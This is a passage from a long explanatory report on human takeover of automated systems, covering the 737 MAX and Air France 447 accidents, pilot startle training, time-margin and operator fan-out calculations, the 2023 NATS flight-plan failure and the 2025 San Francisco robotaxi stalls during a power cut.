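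Even after the first crash, US authorities concluded that 99 of 100 crews could respond successfully within 10 seconds (Polek, 2019, *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*). But two of the three flights on which the NTSB describes this fault crashed. If each crew had a 1% chance of failing, two crashes in three flights would happen by chance about once in 3,400 times. Three flights are a small sample, and crashes attract more attention than faults that a crew handles well. But even if the estimate had been right, a fault that one crew in a hundred cannot handle is hardly acceptable on an airliner unless it almost never occurs.

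### Training for surprise

In 2012, French investigators complained that pilots' training exercises were repetitive and familiar to crews. Mike Gillen, an airline captain and human-factors researcher, thinks targeted training could improve crews' first decisions in an emergency (Jackman, *Training for Startle*, 2017). Landman, Groen and colleagues warn in *Keep Calm and Reframe* that even a minor surprise can make pilots respond by reflex instead of analysing the situation. They have tested three kinds of training, with mixed results.

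The first approach was to make practice less predictable. Ten pilots practised handling faults, such as uneven engine thrust, under changing conditions and in mixed order, without knowing what would come next. Another ten practised the same responses in similar conditions, but grouped by type, and instructors told them beforehand what would happen and what to do. Both groups then faced a new problem. The pilots with unpredictable training were better at applying what they had learned and landing safely, but they were not significantly less surprised and did no better in the control tests.

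The second was a short checklist for pilots who feel startled or surprised. It told them to relax, call out the basic flight readings, identify the problem and make a plan. Twelve pilots learned the checklist, 12 others had the same training without it, and all 24 then flew four startling scenarios. Pilots with the checklist planned further ahead and made more decisions before events forced them to. But the checklist seemed to interfere with their immediate response, and they tended to start it too early. A pilot who stops to relax in a stall before pushing the nose down loses time and altitude, so a pause makes sense only once the aircraft is under control.

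An airline proposed the third method, in which pilots who felt overwhelmed slowly turned their heads from the side window, across the instruments, to their colleague. It was meant to prevent hasty actions and help them regain an overview. Very few used it in the simulated emergency, and most had a low opinion of it. They had received less explanation and practice than the pilots who learned the checklist, so the trial provides little evidence of whether the method would work if pilots used it.

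All three trials took place in simulators, where pilots expect something to go wrong. The pilots who remembered the checklist had also learned it recently. In an airliner, they might first need it years after training, in a real emergency.

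## Air France 447: four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when its airspeed readings failed and its autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was level and its engines were working normally. Within a minute, its pilots had climbed it into a stall. It hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and all 228 people on board died.

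The fullest account is the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The BEA investigates civil aviation accidents for the French state and does not assign blame. Searchers took 23 months to recover the flight recorders from the seabed.

The captain had left the cockpit for his rest period eight minutes before the disconnection. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat, who was 32 and had 2,936 flight hours, was flying. The co-pilot who had taken the captain's seat was monitoring. He was 37, with 6,547 flight hours and more than five times the flying pilot's experience on this type of aircraft. They were crossing a belt of tropical storms, which the flying pilot had been uneasy about for half an hour. He wanted to climb above the clouds, but the air was too warm for the aircraft to go much higher.

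### What the ice did

An airliner calculates its speed from the difference between two pressures. A pitot probe, a small tube pointing into the airflow, measures the total pressure of the oncoming air, and other sensors measure the static pressure of the air around the aircraft. The faster the aircraft flies, the bigger the difference. The A330 has three pitot probes, all heated, but at high altitude ice crystals can collect inside a probe faster than the heater melts them. The measured total pressure then drops, and the computers calculate a speed that is far too low. In the BEA's example, an A330 that should read 272 knots reads 97, and its altitude reading drops by about 300 feet. Such blockages usually clear by themselves within a minute or two.

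On flight 447, the probes iced up within seconds of each other. The computers could not determine which speed reading was correct, so they disconnected the autopilot and then the automatic thrust. They also switched from normal law to alternate law, which changed the rules for converting a pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Normal law limits the angle at which the wings meet the air, so a pilot cannot stall the aircraft even by pulling the stick all the way back. Alternate law removes that limit and leaves only a warning. It also makes the aircraft respond more directly when the pilot rolls it.

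The pilots did not need to act quickly. The BEA simulated about the first 50 seconds without the flying pilot's inputs, and the aircraft rolled slowly but hardly changed its pitch or altitude. It could not have flown like that indefinitely, because the crew had just been slowing down for turbulence and the thrust had locked at a setting too low for level flight. But small roll corrections and a little more power would have given the pilots time to think.

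### The sequence

| Seconds after disconnection | Aircraft, displays and warnings | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alarm sounds; aircraft rolls 8° to the right in 2 s | Flying pilot says "I have the controls" and moves the stick left and back |
| 5 to 8 | Stall warning sounds twice, for a second or less each time; left-hand speed display drops from 275 to 60 knots | Monitoring pilot asks, "What is that?" |
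| 11 | Nose rising to 11°; climb soon reaches 6,000 to 7,000 ft/min | Monitoring pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 13 to 20 | Fault messages change rapidly | Monitoring pilot reads some of them out, in no clear order |
| 20 to 40 | Aircraft reaches 37,000 ft; left-hand speed is correct again from 31 s, at 223 knots | Monitoring pilot repeatedly asks for a descent; flying pilot lowers the nose, but not enough |
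| 44 | Nose just above 6° | Monitoring pilot is about to call the captain |
| 46 | Stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 s; aircraft begins to shake | Flying pilot sets full thrust and pulls back |
| About 61 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots; aircraft peaks at about 38,000 ft | Flying pilot keeps pulling back |
| 92 | Aircraft descending and rolling | Monitoring pilot takes control; flying pilot takes it back almost at once |
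| 97 | Falling through 35,000 ft at about 10,000 ft/min; speeds soon become invalid and the stall warning stops | Captain returns |
| 117 | Engines at idle | Both co-pilots say they have no valid displays |
| About 132 | Speeds become valid and the stall warning returns | Flying pilot lowers the nose |
| About 222 | Below 10,000 ft | Both co-pilots move their sticks at once; flying pilot hands over control |
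| 252 | Ground proximity warnings sound | Nobody has mentioned the stall warning |
| 263 | Aircraft hits the sea with its nose 16° up | |

### A quick takeover

By the measures that driving studies use, this takeover began well. The flying pilot moved the stick within about two to five seconds. About ten seconds after the alarm, both co-pilots had noticed the most important symptom, which was that their airspeed readings were wrong. The aircraft was not yet in serious trouble.

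The pilots lacked a link from the symptom to a response. The alarm signalled that the autopilot had disconnected, but not why. Pilots learn to look for the reason on a central screen that lists faults, but this screen listed only consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but no message reported this. One message gave a maximum speed and none gave a minimum, which could have suggested that the danger was flying too fast.

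Airbus had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. If the failure endangers the flight, pilots following the procedure switch off the automatic systems and set a memorised nose angle and thrust, which keep the aircraft flying safely whatever the speed displays show. The nose angle for cruise was 5°. Once the aircraft is steady, or if it was never in danger, the pilots look up more exact values in a table.

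Both pilots had practised the response to unreliable airspeed in a simulator, the flying pilot only four months earlier. But the exercise took place just after take-off, in normal law and with no alarms, so it looked and sounded nothing like the real failure. It was also unclear whether the memorised steps applied in cruise. When Air France asked in 2008, Airbus replied that pilots needed them only when safety was compromised, which it did not consider the case at cruising altitude.

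The flying pilot also never told his colleague what he was trying to do. He had no training in hand-flying at high altitude, and he swung the stick from side to side, almost to its limits, to keep the wings level while also pulling it back. The BEA can explain the first pull fairly easily. The pilot was startled, the aircraft's nose had dipped slightly, and his display probably showed a false loss of about 300 feet. The BEA is much less sure why he kept climbing. The roll may have taken all his attention, or he may have been half-consciously carrying out his earlier plan to climb out of the clouds.

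The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and asked the flying pilot to descend, but did not name an altitude or a nose angle. The BEA considers these instructions good enough for the moment, and they worked for a while. By 44 seconds, the nose had come down to about 6°, close to what the procedure required. The monitoring pilot apparently thought the flying pilot was correcting the climb, and turned his attention back to the fault.

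He then switched the right-hand display to another source to give the flying pilot a valid speed. That source was still wrong, while the original one was about to recover, so the switch may have kept a false speed on the display for up to 20 seconds longer.

### Stalling without recognising it

A wing produces more lift as it meets the air at a steeper angle, known as the angle of attack. Beyond a certain angle, lift falls again and the wing stalls. In level flight, lift has to equal weight:

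mg = K·P·C·M²

Here m is the aircraft's mass, g is gravity, K is a constant for the aircraft, P is the static pressure of the outside air, C is the lift coefficient and M is the Mach number (the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound). If speed falls, C has to rise to keep the aircraft level, which requires a higher angle of attack. The aircraft had lost speed as it climbed. Since P·M² is roughly proportional to the square of the indicated speed, slowing from 275 to 185 knots meant the wings needed about (275/185)², or 2.2, times the lift coefficient to stay level. At normal cruising speed, an A330's angle of attack is only about 1.5° below the angle that triggers the stall warning.

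Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. The flying pilot raised it, and for 54 seconds a synthetic voice repeated "stall" without either co-pilot remarking on it.

The pilots may not have registered the stall warning. Another alarm, for leaving the assigned altitude, had been sounding for 34 of the previous 46 seconds. The BEA cites studies in which people with a heavy visual workload became insensitive to sounds, particularly rare ones that contradicted what they could see. Without valid speeds, the displays also lacked the marker that normally shows how close the aircraft is to a stall, and the A330 does not display the angle of attack.

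Or the flying pilot may have heard the warning and not believed it. He set full thrust, which would make sense in a stall at low altitude. About 50 seconds later, though, he said he had the impression they "have speed", cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes, as if the aircraft were flying too fast. Pilots learn to fear overspeed, and many associate it with shaking. But on an A330, this kind of shaking occurs only near a stall. In 1974, the crew of a Boeing 727 in the United States made a similar mistake after ice blocked their pitot probes. They attributed the stall warning to high speed, tried to slow down and crashed.

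The flight director may have encouraged him to pull back. It is a pair of green crossbars on each pilot's main display that show how to move the nose to follow the planned flight path. The crossbars disappeared when the measured speeds disagreed and came back automatically whenever two speeds matched again, but they no longer directed the pilot back to 35,000 feet. At one point their target was a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, about the aircraft's actual rate, and from 42 seconds it was a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. When the long stall warning began, they showed that he should raise the nose slightly. Nobody called for the procedure that would have had the pilots switch the crossbars off.

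The stall warning became misleading once the aircraft was deep in the stall. To avoid false alarms, the computers treat angle-of-attack readings as invalid below 60 knots, and the warning cannot sound without them. The probes no longer faced the airflow properly, so the measured speeds fell below 60 knots and the warning stopped, although the stall was worse than ever. When the flying pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by pulling back again, and the warning stopped.

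The captain had to take over a flight he had not followed for nearly ten minutes, and the stall warning stopped within seconds of his arrival. His co-pilots told him that they had lost control and had tried everything. He had to work out the problem from a nose-up attitude, high engine power, a rapid descent and intermittent speed readings, whereas the retired air traffic controllers in the NASA experiment had a display that pointed to the problem. He had 166 seconds left. The BEA believes that by then only an exceptionally determined crew who understood the situation could perhaps have recovered the aircraft.

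### Crews who had the same failure and landed

The BEA also studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s or the closely related A340s lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. Four happened at Air France, four at Qatar Airways, two each at the Brazilian airline TAM and at Air Caraïbes, and one at Northwest Airlines. The autopilot disconnected by itself in all 13, and in 12 the aircraft switched to alternate law for the rest of the flight. The longest continuous loss of a valid speed was 3 minutes and 20 seconds, more than three times as long as on flight 447.

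All 13 crews kept their aircraft within safe limits and later got the autopilot back. Altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents, which followed stall warnings.

As far as the records show, the 13 crews succeeded without carrying out the procedure or setting the memorised nose angle, and four did not recognise the failure as unreliable airspeed. In at least two cases, the crew re-engaged the autopilot while the speeds it relied on agreed but were wrong. The stall warning sounded in nine cases. In a wider set of 17 crews' accounts, many pilots said they found the warning surprising and tended to doubt it.

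Most of these crews survived because they did little. They held roughly the cruising attitude or descended gently, and the airspeed readings came back while they were still puzzled. A crew can therefore get through this failure with a poor understanding of it, but only if the pilots leave the aircraft in a state that remains safe while they think.

On another flight, a TAM A330 in 2003, both pilots pulled back when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose reached 13° and the angle of attack 10°. The first few seconds closely resembled those of flight 447, but when the stall warning sounded, the TAM pilots pushed the nose down hard. They did this several times in four minutes, violently enough to make people on board briefly weightless, and the aircraft's altitude changed by less than 600 feet. The BEA left this flight out of the 13 because it had no report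 from the crew.

### How often do crews fail?

The 13 successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as one in five, although the true rate is probably much lower. If each crew had a probability p of losing control, the chance that all 13 would recover is (1 − p)^13, which is still 5% when p is 0.21. Thirteen recoveries are therefore too few to show that airline pilots almost never fail when they have to take over from automation, and flight 447 alone doesn't show that they usually do.

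Air France's records allow a rough estimate of how often unreliable airspeed in cruise led to a crash. Between May 2008 and March 2009, its A330 and A340 crews reported nine such incidents. After the accident, the airline searched its flight data and found six more that nobody had reported as such. With flight 447, that makes one crash in 16 known cases, or about 6%. The percentage is uncertain because it rests on a single crash, and other incidents may have gone unnoticed, which would lower it. Still, even 1% would be alarming for a failure that happened more than a dozen times at one airline.

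The recovery rate also depends heavily on the failure. All 20 pilots recovered from the surprise stall in Landman and colleagues' simulator, while two of the three flights with the 737 MAX fault crashed. The iced probes fall somewhere between these failures, because they caused confusing alarms but did not make the aircraft counteract the pilots' inputs, as the 737 MAX did.

False airspeed readings had led to fatal crashes before Air France 447. Besides the Boeing 727 in 1974, two Boeing 757s crashed in 1996, one after a pitot probe was blocked, probably by insects, and the other after maintenance staff left tape over the static pressure sensors. We cannot estimate from these accidents how often crews recover, because nobody counted the flights with false readings that landed safely.

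### Which explanation fits best?

The BEA asked whether another crew in the same situation would have reacted the same way. This is a good way to sort the competing explanations, because a factor that affected every crew in that situation cannot by itself explain why only this one crashed.

The earlier crews faced much the same displays, fault messages and doubtful stall warning, and they also failed to use the procedure. The BEA concludes that other crews could well have ignored the first, brief stall warnings too. These weaknesses made an accident possible on any of the flights. Flight 447 stands out for its sustained climb.

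Startle explains well how the climb began, and the TAM flight supports this, but it is a poor explanation for why the climb continued. The flying pilot was still pulling back a minute later, long after the reflex had ended. Lingering confusion may have contributed, but the same alarm surprised other crews, and they did not climb 3,000 feet.

The lack of training in high-altitude flying explains more. Pilots who have flown an A330 by hand in thin air know how little nose-up input it can take. Both co-pilots had practised approaches to a stall only at low altitude, where the normal speed leaves more margin. The usual response there included full thrust and a nose angle of about 12.5°. The flying pilot held a similar angle after the warning, so he may have been applying a rule he had learned for take-off. But nothing suggests that the earlier crews had much more practice at high altitude. Their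 safe flights show that a crew could manage without that practice, as long as they made only small inputs.

Poor coordination probably mattered most between 20 and 46 seconds, when the monitoring pilot had seen the error and there was still time to correct it easily. The captain had made the less experienced co-pilot his deputy without saying so clearly to both men, and had left no instructions for the storms. After the disconnection, the more experienced co-pilot began to lead without formally taking command. A captain in the left-hand seat might have taken control. The cockpit's design also made the monitoring pilot's job harder, because each pilot has his own small sidestick and cannot easily see how the other is moving his.

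The stall warning's design explains less about how the accident began than people sometimes assume. The warning sounded continuously as the aircraft stalled, and went confusingly silent only after the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet per minute. A warning that kept sounding would have helped the captain, but by then recovery was doubtful. The flight director crossbars are more likely to have contributed, since they were displayed during the crucial seconds. But they had also reappeared on all the earlier flights, and became dangerous only once the aircraft was climbing steeply.

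Dependence on automation is the broadest explanation and the hardest to test. Airline pilots rarely fly by hand at cruising altitude, and an internal Air France review found that some of its long-haul pilots had poor handling skills. The flying pilot may also have believed that an Airbus could not stall, which was true until alternate law took effect. Nobody had measured how well he flew by hand before the accident, so we can't say that automation had eroded his skills, and he may never have acquired the ones he needed.

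The recordings are not enough to choose between these accounts, though they do rule out some others. The control surfaces moved as the pilots commanded, the engines responded normally, and the position of the flying pilot's seat makes it unlikely that he pulled back by accident because he was sitting badly. But the flight data recorder did not store the position of the crossbars or the speed on his display, so the BEA had to reconstruct the crossbar positions and could reconstruct the speed only in part. No camera recorded where he was looking. It is still a guess whether he failed to hear the stall warning or heard it and disbelieved it, and the two possibilities call for different remedies.

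### The criminal case

The French courts have disagreed about who was responsible. Investigating judges dismissed the case against Air France and Airbus in 2019, but it still went to trial, and in April 2023 a court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. The court found that the companies had been imprudent in some respects but that nobody had proved this definitely caused the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

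The Paris Court of Appeal reversed this on 21 May 2026. It convicted both companies and held them "solely and entirely responsible", as AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports. Each received the maximum fine of €225,000. According to the aviation magazine Airways, the court reasoned that the companies could have prevented the accident by dealing sooner with known risks, including icing of the probes and inadequate pilot training.

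Airbus and Air France knew about the icing. In December 2008, Airbus told the European regulator about 17 temporary probe blockages on its long-range aircraft since 2003, nine of them in 2008. Air France decided in April 2009 to replace the probes on its whole long-haul fleet. The first batch arrived six days before the accident, and flight 447 still had the old ones. Two of the nine Air France captains who had reported incidents had warned that the failure could destabilise a crew. But regulators and manufacturers had assumed that pilots would recognise the failure quickly and apply the procedure, and because every aircraft had landed safely, nobody had noticed that crews were not doing so.

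The ruling does not settle the dispute over causes, because a court can hold a company responsible for a crew's mistakes if the company should have prepared them better, without deciding why one pilot kept pulling back on the stick. Airbus (2026) objects that the judgment contradicts the prosecutors' submissions and the 2019 dismissal, and is taking the case to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. Air France also said it would appeal, and the dispute could last for years, according to Newsday (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the appeals as of early December 2026.

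## Time needed against time available when many systems fail together

The captain of Air France 447 returned to the cockpit 166 seconds before the aircraft hit the sea, but he had less time than that to save it, because pilots need altitude to recover from a stall. The deadline for taking back control is the last moment at which the right action still works, and it can pass well before anyone comes to harm. Re-entry can therefore succeed only if

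time to notice, understand, decide and act < time until harm can no longer be prevented.

The left side is the time needed and the right side is the time available. This condition is stricter than requiring a positive takeover buffer, because the buffer counts only the time to the first deliberate control input. A driver who touches the brake after 2 seconds but takes another 10 to find the gap on the left and steer into it has needed 12 seconds, of which the buffer counts only 2.

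The margin expresses the difference as a share of the time needed:

margin = (time available − time needed) / time needed.

If that driver has 10 seconds, the margin is (10 − 12)/12, or −17%. With 30 seconds, it is +150%. Because the margin is a proportion, it can be used for a driver with seconds to respond or a control room with hours.

A large average margin can still hide a high risk, because both times vary. Suppose that people need 12 seconds at the median and have 30, and that the time needed follows a log-normal curve with a σ of 0.47, as in the earlier example of takeover times. If the time available is also log-normal, the chance of being too late is

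Φ(−ln(30/12) / √(σₙ² + σₐ² − 2ρσₙσₐ)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value, σₙ and σₐ measure the spread of the two times, and ρ is the correlation between their logarithms. The medians give a margin of +150% in each row of this table.

| Time available | Chance of being too late |
|---|---|
| Always exactly 30 s | 2.6% |
| Varies around 30 s (σₐ = 0.5) | 9% |
| Varies in the same way, and people tend to need longest when they have least time (ρ = −0.5) | 14% |

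The last row is probably the most realistic for serious failures. A fault that sets off many alarms is harder to understand and may also leave less time to respond.

### Denser traffic and slower controllers

Automation can reduce the time available to take back control while increasing the time people need. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (US National Research Council, 1998), a report by a panel of experts, describes how this could happen. Airlines want more flights in the same airspace, and automation can make room for them, partly by letting aircraft fly closer together. If the automation then fails, controllers have less time to separate the aircraft and fewer safe ways to do it, or none if the aircraft are close enough. Controllers who have been less involved also take longer to respond, because they know less about the traffic and have had less practice.

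If a failure leaves controllers 120 seconds to separate two aircraft and they need 50, they have 140% more time than they need, a margin of +140%. Halving the distance between the aircraft cuts the time available to 60 seconds and the margin to +20%. If lack of practice also raises the time needed to 70 seconds, the margin falls to −14%, and the controllers run out of time. Either change alone would have left them enough.

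The panel did not claim that automation always has these effects. Software that spreads out bunches of aircraft can raise capacity without making traffic denser anywhere. Better displays can improve controllers' awareness, and a lighter workload can free up attention for it. Controllers who rely on software to predict conflicts may get worse at predicting them but better at resolving them. The panel drew hypothetical curves of time needed and time available, and called for studies to replace them with data.

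The same failure can be harmless or dangerous depending on the traffic. *Managing System Disturbances in ATM* (Shorrock and Straeter, 2004) drew on interviews with 30 air traffic staff in Europe. One control centre lost all its radar for 100 seconds in the early hours, with no effect on its service. Another lost 60 communication lines for six to eight hours, luckily when there was little traffic. Its controllers could not ring the airports at first because the numbers were stored only as speed dials in the failed telephones, and supervisors had to hand out the full numbers.

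Experiments have tested the part of the panel's argument about people. Shorrock and Straeter describe a series of them, some in flight simulators, in which people had to notice when a system began to respond differently to its controls. Participants were consistently slower and less accurate when an autopilot was in control than when they controlled the system themselves.

In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people without pilot training kept a target centred and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines for faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, and people caught fewer faults than when they monitored the engines themselves. They were 60% less likely to detect a failure if the system's reliability stayed constant than if it varied. But when monitoring the engines was their only task, they did equally well with and without automation. Over-reliance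 may therefore be worst for someone managing many things at once.

The evidence from air traffic control is mixed. The National Research Council cites a 1997 study that linked automatic updating of flight records to poorer awareness when the radar failed. But the retired controllers in NASA's experiment were no slower in the hour-long runs when software found the conflicts for them. None of these experiments varied both traffic density and the degree of automation, so they did not measure the combined effect, though it remains plausible.

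The panel also warned policy makers that planning for the median response time can have very different implications from planning for the slowest. Yet the European safety guidance that Shorrock and Straeter describe compares how fast a hazard develops with the average time people need to recover from it. If a hazard developed in exactly that average time, roughly half of recoveries could come too late.

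### How nuclear analysts calculate the margin

Nuclear safety analysts compare the two times formally. Guidelines for plant fires published in 2012 by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, use the same margin formula. The analyst works out how long after the start of the event an action would still succeed, for example how long the reactor can go without a certain pump. The time available is that period minus the delay before operators get their first sign of trouble. The time needed is the time to diagnose the problem and decide what to do, plus the time to carry out the action, including any walk to the equipment.

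In an invented example, operators must start a pump within 30 minutes, and the alarm sounds after 5. They need 8 minutes to find the cause and 4 to reach the pump and start it. They have 25 minutes and need 12, so the margin is 13 minutes, or 108% of the time needed.

This precision can mislead because the time needed is an estimate. People's performance depends on fatigue, stress and experience, and a junior operator may hesitate to question a senior one's mistake. The National Research Council therefore distrusts exact probabilities of human error, but it recommends a method from a 1981 nuclear study by Hall and colleagues, who multiplied the assumed error rates by different amounts to see where human error greatly affected safety.

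The same method works for time. If the operators in the example took twice as long as expected, the margin would shrink to +4%, and they could still finish in time. If they took three times as long, the margin would be −31%, and they would run out of time.

A calculation for one action also assumes that somebody is free to do it. If one crew had to start three such pumps one after another, it would need up to 36 minutes but have only 25, even though the margin for each pump on its own is +108%.

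### One operator for many machines

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can manage the fan-out. The simplest formula is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1,

where neglect time is how long a machine can run acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person then spends on it, including the time to understand its situation. A vehicle that drives for 59 minutes and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out of 60. While the operator helps one vehicle, the other 59 drive themselves.

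The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes the vehicles need help in perfect rotation. It also assumes that the vehicles are all alike and that the operator never rests or loses time switching between them. Real requests come at irregular intervals, so some have to wait. When a shared cause, such as a storm or a software fault, makes many vehicles need help at the same moment, the assumption of rotation fails completely.

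If three operators look after 100 vehicles that each need one minute of help an hour, they have 100 minutes of work an hour and can handle 180, so they are busy 56% of the time. When requests arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 13 seconds.

If 50 vehicles request help at once and the operators handle three a minute, they will finish with the last vehicle after about 17 minutes. A vehicle that can wait two minutes will get help in time only if it is among about the first six in the queue.

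The delay becomes far worse if the cause persists and vehicles keep returning to the queue.

| Requests from the 100 vehicles | Share of time the operators are busy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One an hour each, at random | 56% | Average wait of about 13 s |
| 50 at once | 100% until the queue clears | Last vehicle finished after about 17 min |
| Each needs help again after 10 min of driving | 100% for as long as the cause lasts | About 70 vehicles standing still at any time, for about 23 min each |

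In the last row, the operators release three vehicles a minute. Each vehicle drives for 10 minutes between requests, so only about 30 can be moving at once. The operators fall behind once each vehicle needs help more than 1.8 times an hour, which is less than double the normal rate.

Hiring enough people to handle the worst moment is possible but wasteful. Finishing 50 simultaneous requests within two minutes would take 25 operators, who would be busy for only 7% of a normal hour. People are also bad at waiting for something to happen, which is how these operators would spend most of their time.

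One minute per interaction may also be optimistic. In the field trials that Mutzenich and colleagues describe, just understanding the situation took 29 seconds when the vehicle could report the cause and 162 seconds when it couldn't. If interactions took only that long, the three operators would be busy 27% of the time in a normal hour when causes were reported. When causes weren't reported, they would have 50% more work than they could do.

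Remote operators need this time because they usually start with no knowledge of the scene. Someone reading in a self-driving car has at least a vague idea of the road, the weather and the speed. A remote operator sees the scene through cameras, which give poorer depth cues, and any sound competes with the noise of the control room. Mutzenich and colleagues cite research in which operators stopped all other work for up to 30% of their time to gain or regain awareness. The operator has some advantages over a driver, such as the vehicle's sensors and information from the rest of the fleet.

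Those advantages could matter most when many vehicles stop for the same reason. Once the operators know that a power cut has turned off the traffic lights, they don't have to diagnose each request from the beginning, but they still have to check that each junction is clear.

### Britain's flight-plan failure

On 28 August 2023, the software that processes flight plans for British air traffic control stopped working. It extracts the part of each flight plan that crosses British airspace and sends it to the controllers' workstations. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the fault began with a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan included the waypoint DVL, the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software matched it to Deauville in France, which has the same code, much as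 entering the letter R had turned the aircraft near Cali towards the wrong beacon. As a result, the flight appeared to leave British airspace before entering it.

The software shut itself down to avoid giving controllers false data. A backup took over, received the same plan and shut down too. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival. The backup had its own power supply and room but ran identical software, so it protected against a broken machine but not against a programming error. If two systems independently fail once in 1,000 days each, both will fail on the same day once in a million days, but the second system adds no protection against an input that can disable both.

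NATS, the company that runs British air traffic control, could still enter plans by hand. It had seven terminals for this, meant for correcting the few plans the software rejected.

| | Flight plans per hour |
|---|---|
| Automatic processing, typical busy period | 800 |
| Manual processing | About 60 |

Staff could enter plans at about 7.5% of the normal rate, so each hour of normal traffic would have taken them more than 13 hours to enter and added 740 plans to the backlog. If all seven terminals were in use, each plan took about seven minutes, and keeping up would have required more than 90 terminals.

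The system always held flight data for the next four hours, but this data gradually became wrong as flights changed speed, route and altitude. NATS estimates that after about two hours there would be too many changes to enter by hand, so only about half of the four hours was usable.

The repair took more than four hours, which gives a margin of about −50% or worse. An engineer with detailed knowledge of the system was on call at home, tried to fix the problem remotely, and then took an hour and a half to reach the site. Whenever engineers reconnected the software, another system sent it the same flight plan and it shut down again. The engineers did not ask a design expert for help for more than three hours, or the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, for more than four. The manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

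NATS might have saved hours by calling the manufacturer at once, although the manufacturer's engineers said NATS's earlier work had helped them rule out several causes. Much of the time needed was spent reaching the people who could understand the fault, a step that simulator studies of a single driver or pilot leave out.

Nobody reported a safety incident caused by the failure, because air traffic managers could limit traffic. They restricted departures bound for British airspace to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from 12:20 and 30 from 13:00. They could not hold aircraft already flying, or those leaving airports outside Europe and its neighbouring regions. Staff at the terminals therefore concentrated on updating data for flights in the air instead of entering new flights. NATS began easing the limits at 15:24 and had lifted them all by 18:03.

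The delays affected more than 700,000 people, and the review puts the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. NATS calculated that restoring 80% of capacity by hand would take about 200 extra staff in the seven busiest months, at £10.75 million a year. On cost alone, that could be worthwhile if such failures happened about every seven years. But NATS also expected so much manual typing to introduce dangerous errors. The review agreed that full manual backup was not justified, but recommended looking for smaller ways to keep more flights moving.

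### San Francisco's power cut

Two years later, a power cut overloaded the people who help driverless cars. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote assistant for confirmation and waits for the answer, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

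Waymo (2026) told the California regulator that this had worked in smaller power cuts and that it worked for hours in this one. Lights were going dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble until about 5 pm, when requests rose far above their usual level and answers began to take longer. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. It reported that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without help, a total of at least 53 hours. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff had to collect the other vehicles.

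Not all of these stops were due to dark traffic lights, since the regulator's definition can also include stops in ordinary congestion. Some accounts also overstate the number of cars involved. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently counting each stop as a separate car.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, mostly successfully. Each car in the area met about eight on average, so it could rejoin the queue soon after leaving it. Five quiet hours followed by a sudden backlog is what one would expect when demand passes a queue's capacity. To confirm this, Waymo would have to publish how many requests it received and how long each took.

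Waymo may have had little spare capacity in December. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for about every 43 vehicles. If each request took one minute, the assistants could keep up only if the average vehicle needed help at most once every 43 minutes. The 829 cars in San Francisco could have occupied all 70 assistants by each requesting help every 12 minutes, leaving nobody for the rest of the fleet. The number on duty in December may have been different, and many requests may take only seconds.

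Stopping is usually a safe response for a car whose passengers can wait, but people who need an ambulance or a fire crew may not be able to. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm, met a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and firefighters arriving at the substation had to move a third. In each case, the time available depended on an emergency that the car's remote assistants might not have known about.

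The telephone line for emergency services also had a queue. Between about 3 and 8 pm, the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. From July 2026, a California law requires companies to let emergency crews reach a person within 30 seconds.

Most reports of stopped cars in the city's records came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, which cancelled new rides but did not free the cars already stuck. The records probably miss many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency. The city also cannot always separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

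Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of requests. It can now mark an area as having a power cut, so cars there need less confirmation at dark traffic lights, and an alert warns staff when requests surge. At a hearing in March 2026, which KQED reported, the company told city supervisors it can bring in more remote assistants when demand rises, but did not say how many people it had hired for this. Waymo also declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic, according to SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority.

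On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis also froze at the same time in Wuhan, China, some of them on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026).

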